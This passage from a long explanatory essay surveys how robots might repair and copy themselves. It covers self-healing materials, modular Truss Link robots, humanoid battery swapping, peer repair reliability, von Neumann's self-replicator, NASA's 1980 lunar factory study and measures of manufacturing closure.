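The researchers refilled the muscle with dyed water and it didn't leak. They don't give a figure for the seal's strength, and they don't know how many times the muscle can heal, though separate samples of the skin went through six rounds of damage and resetting. The paper also doesn't describe an onboard controller that would decide when to start the repair. Even so, this is about as complete as self-healing currently gets, because the muscle detects, locates and closes the hole without tools or spare parts.

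### Swapping modules

Replacing a part avoids the problem of restoring its material. A modular robot consists of many similar units that can attach and detach. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (Alattas, Patel and Sobh, 2017) describes how such a robot repairs itself by finding the failed unit, ejecting it and putting a spare in its place.

The best-known recent example is from Columbia University, where Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots out of a single kind of bar called a Truss Link. Their paper, *Robot Metabolism*, appeared in *Science Advances* in July 2025. Each bar weighs 280 grams and uses motors to stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnetic ball at each end swivels to meet other magnets, so bars can join at almost any angle. A bar detaches by pulling its magnet inside its tip. The team defines robot metabolism by two conditions: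 a robot must grow without physical help, except from robots made of the same parts, and it may take in only energy and more of those parts.

A lone bar can only crawl back and forth. In the main experiment, six bars joined to form a triangle and a three-pointed star. These combined into a diamond with a tail, which crawled off a ledge, leaned on an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar to use as a walking stick.

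The walking stick made the robot 66.5 percent faster down a 10-degree slope, raising its speed from about 11 to 18 centimetres a minute. Each step covered less ground but took 16 seconds instead of 36. The robot also tended to veer off course.

Two other experiments tested repair. In one, robots crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge, broke apart at their magnets and reassembled. Several attempts failed, some because bars rolled away. In the other, the tetrahedron replaced a walking stick whose battery was treated as dead. It first latched on to a fresh bar. The dead bar shrank and let go, as the team had programmed bars to do when their charge runs low, and rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled twice to get into position, picked up the new bar and was walking again after a little over six minutes.

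A person at a keyboard steered the bars in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting pre-programmed movements. The operator and the team needed 37 attempts to learn the controls and adjust the course before the tetrahedron experiment worked. One robot succeeded in helping others fold into a tetrahedron in three of the last ten attempts. To see what would happen without a person, the team ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each, in which bars moved at random. The diamond with a tail formed in 44.3 percent of them, but a tetrahedron never did.

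The bars do the fitting, but a person does most of the locating and checking. A bar whose motor fails can't repair it and has to be thrown away, at a cost of more than $200 in materials. Wyder and colleagues showed that a robot's body can shed a dead part and take in a new one without tools.

Scaling this up to useful work is hard. Adding bars increases a robot's weight faster than its magnets' grip, and structures with more than four bars meeting at a point tend to come apart. Mark Yim, who runs a modular robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in 2000 that modular robots promised to be versatile, cheap and reliable. In the Financial Times' *Can we make robots that eat other robots?*, he now says of them, "They can't do anything, they're super expensive and they break all the time." A humanoid can still use a few large modules with standard connectors, which are the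 useful part of the idea.

### Robots with tools

Ackerman's *Japanese Researchers Teaching Robots to Repair Themselves* describes how, in 2019, researchers at the University of Tokyo taught the PR2, a two-armed research robot, to tighten its own screws. They gave it design files with the position of every screw. The robot could tell when its pose didn't match its digital model, but not which screw was loose, so it either checked the screws from time to time or relied on a person to point out the loose one. It used the same skill to attach a hook to itself for carrying a bag. Roberts notes that a robot can repair itself this way only if it doesn't need the part during the repair.

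Curt Bererton had already avoided that limitation at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 2000s. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes his pair of simple robots, which could detect and diagnose faults and swap each other's electrical modules with a mechanism like a forklift's. Bererton wanted to show sceptics that robots could repair each other with the technology of the time, and he showed it for robots designed around the forklift mechanism.

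UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, applied the same principle to a humanoid. Its Walker S2 changes its own battery in three minutes without powering down, according to EyeShenzhen's *Walker S2 swaps its own battery without powering down* (2025). China Daily's *Humanoid robot Walker S2 launches autonomous battery swapping* (2025) credits three features: two batteries that share the load, a standard quick-change compartment, and two arms that work together. The robot can run on one battery while it changes the other.

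The battery change covers all five steps, mostly because UBTECH made each one easy. A charge meter detects the need, the battery is always in the same place, the charging station holds the spare, the compartment guides the spare in, and the meter confirms that it works. If somebody stocks the station with new packs, the robot can also replace batteries that have worn out. But the task involves no broken parts or screws, and the robot always makes the same movements, so it does not show that the Walker S2 could change its own elbow. The robot's use in workplaces is also still at an early stage. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that Airbus bought some in 2026 for what it called an "early concept testing phase".

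Changing an elbow requires general skill with tools, which humanoids are acquiring. *MOTIO* (2026) describes a program with which a humanoid closes a vise in 48 seconds. The hand turns the handle half a turn, lets go and grips it again, taking seven seconds each time. After a final squeeze, the robot withdraws both hands and checks for seven seconds that the workpiece stays put. The paper also describes a program for using a ratcheting screwdriver on a 5-millimetre screw. Such a screw advances 0.8 millimetres per turn, so driving it 10 millimetres deep takes 25 half-turns, or about three minutes at the vise's pace of seven seconds each. A cover with eight screws would take 23 minutes to remove and as long to put back. That is slow, but well within the ten hours per repair available to a fleet whose hands last a month.

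Remote control can stand in for skill that robots lack. People on the ground already operate Dextre, a robot on the International Space Station, to exchange batteries of about 100 kilograms, according to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026). The paper also mentions a robotic servicing spacecraft launched in July 2026, though the launch doesn't show that it can complete a repair on its own. The paper calculates that if each of 100 robots needs one half-hour intervention a day, operators have to supply 50 hours of work a day, or about six people's shifts. At five minutes per intervention, the total falls to 8.3 hours, or about one person's shift. Remote repair isn't self-repair, since it uses human labour, but it would let a company have robots do the physical work of maintaining its fleet before they could handle every repair themselves.

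### Working around the damage

A robot can sometimes recover its function without repairing the broken part. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully et al., 2015) demonstrated this with a six-legged robot. Before any damage, a computer simulated the intact robot and collected about 13,000 gaits, arranged by how much they used each leg, and recorded the speed of each gait.

After losing a leg, the robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed and measured its actual speed. If the gait was slower than predicted, the program lowered the predictions for that gait and similar ones, with smaller reductions for less similar gaits. The robot then tried the best remaining candidate. It stopped when a gait it had tried reached at least 90 percent of the highest speed still predicted for any other. Without diagnosing the damage, the robot finished in less than two minutes because each trial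 ruled out hundreds of gaits that relied on the missing leg.

*Reset-free trial-and-error learning for robot damage recovery* (2018) later made the trials less disruptive by letting a damaged robot learn while it carried on with its task, instead of returning to a starting point after each attempt. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) extends damage recovery to materials whose properties come from their internal geometry, and shortens the recovery time from minutes to seconds.

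Relearning covers only detection and checking. It suits robots with spare limbs. A six-legged robot can walk on five legs, but a humanoid with a failed knee falls over. Its arms tolerate damage better, since many have seven joints and six are enough to place the hand in any position at any angle. With one joint locked, the arm could still do some of its work, though within a smaller space. But the damage remains, and the healthy joints wear faster. Relearning is best thought of as a way for the robot to finish its shift or reach another robot for help.

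### Four faults compared

The table applies each approach to four common faults in a humanoid.

| Fault | Healing material | Module swap | Tools and a spare | Relearned movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn gear | No | Yes, with a whole new joint or limb | Yes, with a new actuator | Partly |
| Torn skin | Yes, in minutes to a day | Yes, with a new panel | Yes, with a new glove | Partly, with less sense of touch |
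| Broken wire | Yes, for small currents | Yes, if the wire is inside the module | Yes, but the work is fiddly | Partly, without that joint |
| Dead chip | No | Yes | Yes, with a new circuit board | Only if the chip served one joint |

Gears are the most important case because they wear in every joint. Healing materials can repair a cut because all the material is still there, but no healing polymer or metal replaces what wear removes as fine dust. A metal that melts easily can heal a crack. The robot skin in *VSL-Skin* (2026) contains struts of such an alloy, and a broken strut works again after one cycle of melting and setting. But melting a steel gear tooth would destroy the hardness and precise shape it needs. Software can compensate for some of the wear by making the elbow always approach its target from the same side, which takes up the play in the gears before the hand arrives. This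 stops working when something pushes the arm from the other side.

Self-repair is more promising for wires. Markvicka and his colleagues had used liquid-metal droplets for wiring before they used them to detect cuts. Cutting such a circuit makes nearby droplets burst and form a new path around the gap, without interrupting the signal, Physics World reports. *Robust and Multifunctional Liquid-Metal Embedded Elastomers for Ultrastretchable Electronics* (2021) describes a display that kept working while its power and data lines were being cut, torn and partly removed. But the droplet circuits in the Nebraska muscle burned out at roughly 1.5 to 3.5 amps, depending on their width. An elbow motor that delivers 250 watts from a 48-volt supply draws more than 5 amps. Self-healing wires are therefore better suited to fingertip sensors than to powering joints.

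Chips fail in internal structures far too small for any of these methods to reach, so a robot can only replace the chip or carry a second one.

### When to heal and when to replace

For most of a humanoid's body, the kind of damage determines how it can be repaired. Healing can work for cuts and cracks in parts that can be soft. Robots will have to replace gears, bearings, motors, chips and batteries, which fail in other ways and account for most of the cost and most of the breakdowns.

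Where both healing and swapping the part would work, the cheaper method depends on how long each takes and the price of the new part. At the $26 an hour that a robot saves in wages, a nine-minute heal costs $3.90 in lost work, and a five-minute swap costs $2.17 plus the part, so healing is cheaper if the part costs more than $1.73. An eight-hour heal costs $208 if the robot works round the clock, so replacing a cheap glove would cost less than healing it. If the robot works only two shifts, it can heal during the third without losing any work.

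Self-healing is also more useful where failed parts are hard to reach. ASME's *The Rise of Self-Healing Robots* reports that Markvicka has in mind battlefields, farms and implants in the human body, where reaching a failed part may be impossible. Healing is much less useful in a warehouse with a shelf of spares. It would be more useful in an industry that makes its own spares, because a part that heals doesn't use up robot labour in a factory. Even there, it would save little labour unless motors and gears could heal too.

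Designers can also combine self-healing with replaceable parts. *VSL-Skin* proposes sections that break on purpose to protect the expensive parts behind them, and then heal. A humanoid's wrist could have a similar section that breaks in a fall and then heals, while the actuators remain replaceable.

### Why two robots are better than one

A robot that repairs itself is limited by what it can reach and see. The PR2 could reach only some of its own screws. A humanoid can't bring its right hand to its right elbow, so it has to repair that elbow with only its left hand. It also can't easily see its own back. *Exploring home robot capabilities by medium fidelity prototyping* (2017) describes a robot that looked for a mirror, found a letter missing from the sign on its body, and wrote the letter back in with a marker. This method works for a sign but would be awkward for replacing a shoulder.

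Some repairs also disable the robot doing them. The Walker S2 can change one battery because it has another, but a robot that unplugs its only computer cannot finish the repair. A robot also cannot easily stand on a leg while removing it. A second robot has two working hands, a clear view and its own power supply. It can also check a new elbow with its own accurate joint sensors, whereas the damaged robot may be measuring the error with a faulty sensor.

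With two robots, the danger is that both break down at once. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* calculates how often that happens. If each robot fails λ times a year and a repair takes τ years, the pair has 2λ failures a year, and each time the other robot has a chance of about λτ of failing before the repair is done. Both are therefore out of action together about 2λ²τ times a year. If each robot fails once every five years, this happens about once in 2,300 years with a 48-hour repair and once in 18,000 years with a six-hour repair.

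Humanoids with short-lived hands would do much worse. If each breaks down every 124 hours and takes another robot ten hours to fix, a pair working round the clock would last only about 900 hours, or five and a half weeks, before both were broken. In a group of ten, the chance that all ten are broken at a given moment is far below one in a billion. Peer repair is therefore realistic for a fleet long before it is for a lone robot in someone's home.

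The calculation assumes that robots fail independently. A bad software update or a faulty batch of gears could disable all ten at once, and adding an eleventh identical robot wouldn't help. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* therefore recommends using different kinds of robots with separate equipment.

It also lists what a robot needs so that another can repair it: places to grab it while it is limp, joints that release from the outside, interchangeable actuators and controllers, independent power and data connections, and a way to recalibrate it. All of these are ordinary mechanical design, and none requires a new material. Atlas, with its quick-change limbs, probably has several of them already. If a limb is too awkward for a robot to change on the spot, robots could tow each other to a repair station, as Bererton suggested. A person would then not have to fetch them, and the station could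 hold the broken arm still. A demonstration of one Atlas changing another's arm without an operator would be much stronger evidence that robots could maintain a fleet than a skin that heals faster.

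## Test a claim that a machine copies itself

A robot that can change another robot's arm still depends on whoever makes the arm. Robots would need no outside supplier if they and their factories could make every part of both. Researchers have been building machines that copy themselves, in some sense, since the 1950s. How hard it is for a machine to copy itself depends almost entirely on what it starts with.

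*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, gives an extreme example. A row of identical industrial robots stands beside a conveyor belt. The first robot works, and each of the others lacks only a fuse. The first picks a fuse off the belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up. The robot has reproduced, since there are now two working robots instead of one, but whoever built the row did nearly all the work. At the other extreme would be a machine that could copy itself out of a hot gas of random atoms. People fall in between. Human genes hold far too little information to place every atom in a body, and the rest of the order comes from a rich environment, including food that other organisms have made.

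A forecaster can place a claim between these extremes by asking what people supplied, what the machine made, how many types of parts it handled, and who did the rest of the work.

### How a machine can hold its own plans

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on the theory of self-replicating machines, in the late 1940s. Sceptics had two arguments that a machine could never copy itself. One was that machines only make things simpler than themselves, as a car plant makes cars. The other was that a machine needs a description of itself to build a copy. Because the description is part of the machine, it has to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

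Von Neumann's design avoids the regress. It has a constructor, which builds whatever a description tells it to build, a copier, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller, which tells the other two when to act. It also has a stored description that covers the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself. The machine copies itself in three steps:

1. The controller gives the description to the constructor, which follows it and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
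2. The controller gives the same description to the copier, which duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy, so the description never has to describe itself. Similarly, a manual for building a workshop and a photocopier doesn't need pictures of its own pages, because the photocopier can copy them.

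Biologists later found the same arrangement in living cells. Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, compares the constructor to ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and assemble proteins. Other molecules copy the instructions. The design also shows that the argument about car plants is wrong, because a constructor that can build any machine from a given set of parts can build one as complex as itself.

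Von Neumann first imagined a robot in a "sea" of spare parts. The robot picks up a part, checks it against its instructions, and throws it back if it isn't the one it needs. This description was too informal to convince a determined sceptic, so he moved the problem to an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. He designed a pattern of squares that builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the grid. By one estimate from 1955, such a pattern would need at least 100,000 squares and about a million bits of instructions.

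The grid machine could copy itself but could hardly repair itself, because it had no general way to determine what state a square was in. Richard Laing showed in the 1970s that another kind of machine could examine itself. The machine would build a small inspector that moves over it and reports the type and position of every component. It could then build a copy from the report, or find a fault by comparing the report with its stored plans. Self-repair and self-replication therefore require separate proof.

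### What the design leaves out

Von Neumann proved that self-replication is logically possible. His proof leaves most of the engineering problems unsolved, because his imaginary robot is given so much that a real one would have to make or find for itself.

The robot's biggest help is that the sea contains exactly the components it needs, already finished. A humanoid with the same help would be surrounded by working actuators, charged batteries and programmed computers. Von Neumann knew this was a choice, and pointed out that anyone could make the problem trivial by choosing complicated enough parts, or hopeless by insisting on placing every atom.

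Energy is free too. The robot never has to find fuel or build a power station, and neither does the pattern on the grid.

Nothing wears out, either. A real factory has to use some of its output to replace worn parts. Suppose a 100-tonne factory makes 100 tonnes of machinery a year, and a fifth of its own machinery wears out in that time. Replacing it takes 20 tonnes of the output, so a copy takes 15 months instead of 12.

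### Four kinds of closure

Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure, the share of its needs that a system supplies for itself, into closure of matter, energy and information. Matter divides further into parts and materials:

- Parts closure means that the system can make every component it contains, down to the last screw. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that it must also make all the tools needed to manufacture those components.
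- Materials closure means that it can extract every element it uses and turn it into the right alloys and chemicals.
- Energy closure means that it can power all this, and can build the power supply for each copy.
- Information closure means that it can direct the work without instructions from outside.

In each case the system must make the right kinds of things, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. A factory that can make bearings, but only half as many as it needs, doesn't have parts closure.

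Parts closure is hard because each missing part can call for a new machine, which contains new parts of its own. To make a shaft, the system needs a lathe, and the lathe needs bearings, which need a grinding machine. Freitas and Gilbreath give the condition for this to end. If making each kind of part requires k new kinds on average, a list that starts with N kinds grows to:

N ÷ (1 − k)

A system with 1,000 kinds of part therefore ends up with 2,000 if k is 0.5, and 10,000 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the list never ends. Designers can lower k by using the same few parts everywhere and avoiding anything that needs a special machine.

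Materials closure depends on where the system is. For each element, the amount of raw soil needed to make a kilogram of product is:

R = share of the element in the product ÷ (share recovered × share of the element in the soil)

Suppose a robot is half aluminium and 1 percent copper, and a plant on the Moon recovers 93 percent of each metal from the soil. Lunar soil is 6.8 percent aluminium, so each kilogram of robot needs 7.9 kilograms of soil for its aluminium. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so the copper in the same kilogram of robot needs about 750 kilograms of soil. A designer would do better to wind the motors with aluminium wire than with copper.

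The boundary of the system matters even more. The world's industry as a whole already has parts and materials closure, because it makes all the machines that make its machines, but it can't run without people. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who published a shorter account of the lunar factory, note that economies with people in them can replicate too.

An industry could come to copy itself by two very different routes. Engineers could design a compact "seed" that does the work of thousands of specialised plants, though Freitas and Zachary say that nobody knows how small such a seed could be. Or robots could take over the jobs in existing plants, one after another, since those plants together already have closure. The second route needs far more robots but no new kind of chip plant. Failure to build a compact seed is therefore only weak evidence that an industry run by robots is far away.

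### NASA's factory on the Moon

NASA's ten-week study in the summer of 1980 chose the compact approach. Its best-known design starts with a seed of 100 tonnes, about what four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots level a site and use focused sunlight to melt the soil into paving slabs. They then unpack a circular factory, 120 metres across, under a canopy of solar cells.

Mining robots dig soil from a ring around the factory. A chemical plant uses hydrofluoric acid to extract elements from the soil, a fabrication section casts and cuts parts, and assembly robots put them together. Other robots do repairs. The factory grows outwards and can build new seeds for other sites.

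The team assumed a replication time of one year and a seed mass of 100 tonnes as reasonable figures, then estimated what machinery could copy itself in that time. The year is a "working year", equal to two calendar years in a table of growth rates, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night.

The 90 to 96 percent closure often attributed to the study comes from earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to copy themselves. The remaining 4 to 10 percent would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, all of which a humanoid's joints need. The study's own lunar design was meant to import nothing after the seed. Freitas and Merkle describe the goal as complete closure of materials, energy and parts, including chips, but not necessarily of information, since people on Earth could have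 directed some of the work.

The case for materials closure is fairly detailed. The team calculated that a factory limited to 18 elements would need 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery, while one using the 84 elements that American industry used would need 2,984. Most of that soil would be needed for the last 10 percent of closure, since 2 to 14 kilograms would be enough to reach 90 percent in either case. Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that importing the last 5 to 10 percent may well be cheaper.

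Parts closure rests on a much looser argument. An appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, assumes that an average part weighs 100 grams, so the seed has about a million parts, of perhaps a thousand kinds. One robot would make moulds for nearly all of them, at an average of 30 seconds each. To prove closure, the team needed to list every part and show that the factory could make enough of it. They estimated that this would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system, and didn't do it. Instead they argued that machines everywhere consist of parts such as bolts, shafts, springs and gaskets, and that casting, laser cutting and two other processes could make all of these.

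Chips are the weakest point. The appendix lists the chip plant at 7 tonnes and about 20 kilowatts, based on a personal communication. The main table lists 3 tonnes for electronics in brackets, but its total is correct only if that figure is left out. One of the newest machines for printing circuit patterns on chips weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the entire seed, and a chip plant needs many other machines. Older kinds of chip need much lighter equipment, so a small plant may be possible. Alex Ellery of Carleton University has suggested using vacuum tubes instead, which are bulky and slow but far easier to make.

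The power supply is also uncertain. A circle 120 metres across catches about 15 megawatts of sunlight when the Sun is overhead. Solar cells with 15 percent efficiency, which the team assumed for another design, would convert this to 2.3 megawatts. That covers the 1.7 megawatts the team allotted to the seed, but their estimates for the separate sections total between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts.

Freitas and Gilbreath made a serious attempt to list what a self-copying factory needs, and they found no physical law that would prevent one. Their study is not evidence that anyone knows how to build one. They call its numbers crude estimates and its design a "proof of principle".

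### What 4 percent adds up to

A system with 96 percent closure sounds almost independent. If it weighs 100 tonnes, each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. One system that doubles ten times becomes 1,024, of which 1,023 are new, and together the new ones need 4,092 tonnes of imports. That is 41 times the mass of the original seed. In general:

imports = (1 − closure) × mass of one system × (2ⁿ − 1)

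where n is the number of doublings. At 99 percent closure the same growth needs 1,023 tonnes, and at 90 percent it needs 10,230.

Imports also limit how fast the factories can multiply. If suppliers can send only 400 tonnes a year, the factories can add at most 100 copies a year, however many factories there are, so growth becomes linear instead of exponential. On Earth, the suppliers could expand too, but then how fast the robot industry grows depends on how fast people can build ordinary factories.

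Partial closure is still useful if it improves over time. Suppose the imports needed for each copy halve every time the number of machines doubles. The first doubling makes one copy with 4 tonnes of imports, the second makes two copies with 2 tonnes each, and so on. Each doubling therefore needs 4 tonnes in total, and ten doublings need 40. By the tenth, each copy needs less than 8 kilograms. An industry could therefore grow about a thousandfold before it reached full closure, as long as people kept supplying the remaining imports.

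### Why closure by mass flatters a system that can't make chips

Those last few kilograms would probably be chips. If a 70-kilogram humanoid contains 100 grams of them, a robot industry that made everything else would have 99.86 percent closure by mass, but it couldn't build a working robot without importing chips. The chips for a million humanoids would weigh 100 tonnes, about the load of one large cargo aircraft, but the industry that makes them includes some of the world's most complex factories.

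Mass was a sensible measure for the NASA team because they wanted to know how much a rocket would have to carry, and chips are cheap to launch. Someone forecasting self-sufficient AI wants to know what would stop if people stopped working, and a part's weight has almost no bearing on that.

Other averages have the same fault, though some flatter less. By McKinsey's estimate, computing is at least a tenth of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so closure by cost would be at most 90 percent without chips. If the robot has a thousand kinds of part and the industry can make all but one, closure by kind is 99.9 percent. The number of complete robots depends on the scarcest part:

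number of copies = the smallest value, over all parts, of (number available ÷ number needed per copy)

A system that makes enough limbs for 1,000 robots and enough batteries for 800, but no chips, can't complete any robots on its own. A warehouse with chips for 500 robots would let it build 500 before it had to stop. Stockpiles can thus make a system look self-sufficient for a while, and a short demonstration wouldn't reveal that it depends on them.

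A useful report of closure should therefore list the parts the machine cannot make and give the number of people who make them. For example, "everything except chips, bearings and magnets" is more informative than "97 percent".

### Machines that people have built

Freitas and Gilbreath proposed four phases for developing a self-copying factory that make a good scale for judging other machines. In phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from ready-made subassemblies. In phase B, it also assembles other useful products. In phase C, it receives only bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make the parts. In phase D, it starts from soil and ore. The copy must also make a copy, which the team called the fertility test. A machine fails this test if it builds a working duplicate that lacks something it needs to copy itself.

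The British geneticist Lionel Penrose built some of the earliest self-copying machines in the 1950s with his son Roger. They cut plywood blocks in two shapes, with hooks, and set them in a row on a track. When somebody shook the track, the loose blocks bumped into each other but didn't join. If the row included two blocks that were already hooked together, the tilted pair tipped its neighbours until they hooked together in the same order. Because the two shapes could join in either order, each pair passed on one bit of information. But the blocks made no parts, and the person shaking the track supplied the energy.

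In the early 2000s, Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built a LEGO robot that moved around a prepared work area, collected parts and assembled a robot like itself. Freitas and Merkle describe the four parts as "complex", which is accurate, since the controller alone was a ready-made computer. This is a simple form of phase A. The LEGO factory and the students had already done nearly all the difficult work of making the robot when they produced the parts.

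Zykov and colleagues (2005), then at Cornell University, reduced the number of part types to one, a 10-centimetre cube with a motor, electromagnets and a small computer that held the complete plan. A diagonal cut let one half of the cube swivel against the other, so a stack of cubes could bend. A stack of four picked up new cubes from fixed feeding points and built a second stack in about two and a half minutes. The unfinished copy helped near the end. People made the cubes and kept the feeding points stocked, and the table supplied the power. Hod Lipson, who led the work, later ran the laboratory that made the Truss Links.

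The number of part types can be a poor measure of how advanced a self-copying robot is. The Cornell robots look more advanced than the LEGO robot because they use only one type of part, but that part is a cube that is itself a small robot. A stack that adds a cube is closer to the industrial robot inserting a fuse than to a factory making a motor.

Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project at the University of Bath in 2005 to design a 3D printer that could print its own parts, with plans that anyone could use. The early machines printed about half of their parts by count, excluding nuts and bolts. Their owners bought the motors, circuit boards, steel rods, belts and heated nozzle, and fed in the plastic. They also assembled the machine, which takes many hours of careful work.

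So RepRap skips phase A but does part of phase C, which is harder than anything the LEGO and Cornell robots do. It passes the fertility test if the owner's labour is allowed, because in 2008 a printer made from another RepRap's parts began printing parts for a third. Bowyer compares the machine to a flower that depends on bees. By that standard it has done well, since the team estimated that people had built about 4,500 in the first two and a half years. RepRap couldn't print motors, precision metal parts or electronics, which also make humanoids hard to copy.

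Xenobots are clusters of frog cells, less than a millimetre across, that swim in a dish. In early 2021 Gershenson and Čejková wrote that xenobots could neither replicate nor evolve. Later that year Kriegman and colleagues reported, in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, that swimming clusters had pushed loose frog cells into piles. After about five days, the larger piles became swimming clusters, and some of these made more piles. After a computer search for better shapes, the team cut the parents into a C, which gathered cells more effectively, but the process still died out after a few generations.

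Both sides can accept the same description of what happened in the dish, but they dispute whether to call it reproduction. Supporters can point to von Neumann's robot, which also moves among loose parts and gathers them into something that works like itself. Critics reply that the parents pass on no instructions. The C-shaped clusters had round offspring, so the shape that made the parents good at the job wasn't inherited. The cells also did the difficult part themselves, by sticking together and growing the hairs they swim with, and the researchers had to supply fresh cells for each generation. The choice of word hardly matters for robots, because no factory can buy parts that grow into a machine after being pushed together.

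| Machine | What people supplied | What it made | Types of part | Who did the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose blocks | Cut blocks, one hooked pair | More hooked pairs | 2 | A person shook the track |
| LEGO robot | Finished subassemblies, work area | One robot, by assembly | About 4 | People and the LEGO factory made the parts |
| Cornell cubes | Finished cubes, power | A stack of four, by assembly | 1 | People made and restocked the cubes |
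| RepRap | Plastic, power, motors, electronics, metal parts | About half its parts | Dozens | The owner assembled it |
| Xenobots | Living frog cells | Piles of cells | 1 | The cells developed by themselves |

None of these machines both makes and assembles its parts, even when people supply the difficult ones. Doing both would be a much larger advance than copying a robot from fewer modules or in less time.

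### Machines made from standard blocks

One way to reduce the number of different parts is to build everything from a small set of blocks, as living cells build proteins from 20 amino acids. If a machine handles only a few kinds of block, the list of parts it needs can't keep growing.

Lano works this out in more detail than most, though only in theory and computer simulation. The basic material is a plain cube. A "mover" cube expands to twice its length and pushes its neighbours, a "gluer" joins cubes together, "sorters" tell types of cube apart, and a dissolving cube holds parts in place during construction. The instructions are stored on a tape of cubes with bumps.

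The tape works much as it does in von Neumann's design. One machine reads it by trying carriers against it, each of which has bumps and holds one cube. A carrier with the wrong bumps doesn't fit and drops out. When a carrier fits, a conveyor moves it along with the tape, and another mover pushes its cube into the building machine. The cubes arrive in the order the tape specifies, and the building machine glues them into rows, then sheets, then a solid object. A separate machine copies the tape.

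Lano concludes that the system needs at least eight types of block, and that getting below 16 takes "some imaginative tricks". With eight types, it would consist of 19 small machines of about 120 blocks each, or 2,280 blocks. The tape that holds the instructions would need another 72,960, or 97 percent of the blocks in each copy. A memory chip could replace nearly the whole tape, but then the system would have to make memory chips.

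The sorting is slow. A cube can arrive in any of 24 orientations and the sorter recognises only one, so it needs about 25 attempts per cube. Other problems remain unsolved. The building machine can't rotate what it makes, and a jam in one machine can stop all the others. Lano gives no estimate for wear, and the simulated world has no gravity.

The largest gap is the supply of blocks. Lano argues that mechanical self-replication is within reach of current technology, but the system receives an unlimited number of finished movers. A mover is an actuator, one of the hardest parts of a humanoid to make. The design has good parts closure for whole machines but none for blocks.

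Physical versions have the same gap, since people also make the bars for Columbia's Truss Links. Neil Gershenfeld's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed small robots that assemble light structures from identical blocks, and aims to have them build more robots from mostly the same blocks. This could greatly simplify assembly. It will do more for closure if the blocks become simple enough for the robots to make, for instance by separating a motor into a magnet, a coil and a frame that a machine can stamp out.

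Standard blocks also reduce performance. A gearbox made of cubes would be heavier and less precise than one with ground steel teeth, and a humanoid's elbow has little spare room. An industry with plenty of robots might accept worse machines in its mines and warehouses if it could make them itself, but worse parts would be harder to accept in a robot's hands.

### What became of NASA's five-year demonstration

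The NASA team proposed starting in the laboratory, with a demonstration of phase A, rather than on the Moon. They estimated that the demonstration would take about five years and cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 dollars, or very roughly $20 million to $200 million today.

In the plan Freitas and Merkle describe, a robot arm similar to the PUMA, a common industrial model, would stand next to a store of about two dozen types of subassembly. The arm would bolt the new robot's base to the floor, install the electronics, and add the waist, shoulder, elbow and wrist joints, followed by a camera. It would then plug in the new robot's power cord, copy its own program to a diskette, put the diskette into the new robot's computer and press the start button. This would all take less than an hour. The second robot would then build a third and so pass the fertility test.

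The difficulties the team listed were practical. Workers built robot arms by hand, and nobody had designed the arms for other robots to assemble. Most arms were also too weak to lift their own large parts. Charles Spalding of Unimation, which made the PUMA, agreed that five years would probably be enough with adequate money and staff.

NASA never built the demonstration. Freitas and Merkle credit the Johns Hopkins LEGO robot with achieving "a significant portion" of it 22 years later. That is generous, since the LEGO robot was a small vehicle with four parts, while the PUMA had about 500 distinguishable parts, which the plan grouped into two dozen. But the university laboratory that built the LEGO robot spent far less than $5 million on it.

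The plan's later stages have gone less well. In *Realization*, the section of the NASA report that sets out the programme, robots next assemble their subassemblies from motors, bearings and gears, and then build the machines that make those parts. The suggested timeline reaches "operational readiness" about 20 years after the start, so if NASA had begun in 1981, the technology for a self-copying factory would have been due around 2000.

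The team estimated what a funded programme could do, and there was no such programme, so it would be unfair to count this as a failed forecast. The five-year estimate may have been right. But a forecaster who had predicted 1985 would have been badly wrong, for reasons that had little to do with robotics. The demonstration would have produced robots that cost far more than hand-built ones, so no company had a reason to pay for it, and NASA had other uses for the money. To turn "five years with funding" into a date, a forecaster also has to estimate when somebody will have a reason to provide the funding.

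That reason is stronger now. Humanoid makers want cheap assembly whether or not they care about self-replication, so they could reach phase A as a by-product of cutting costs. They have less commercial reason to pursue phases C and D, because they can buy bearings and chips from suppliers that already make them by the million. A company gains almost nothing by raising its closure from 90 percent to 100 percent, and may lose a great deal. Full closure is therefore more likely to come from automation spreading through the suppliers' plants than from one company deciding to build a machine that copies itself.

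## Find out how much of robot production robots do

If full closure comes from automation spreading through suppliers' plants, forecasters can track how far it has spread. In 2026, three humanoid makers announced that they had automated much of their production or put robots to work in it. Their announcements are mostly about final assembly. The earlier stages include mining and making machine tools, chips, magnets and actuators, and people still work at every stage, including final assembly.

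### Who puts the robot together

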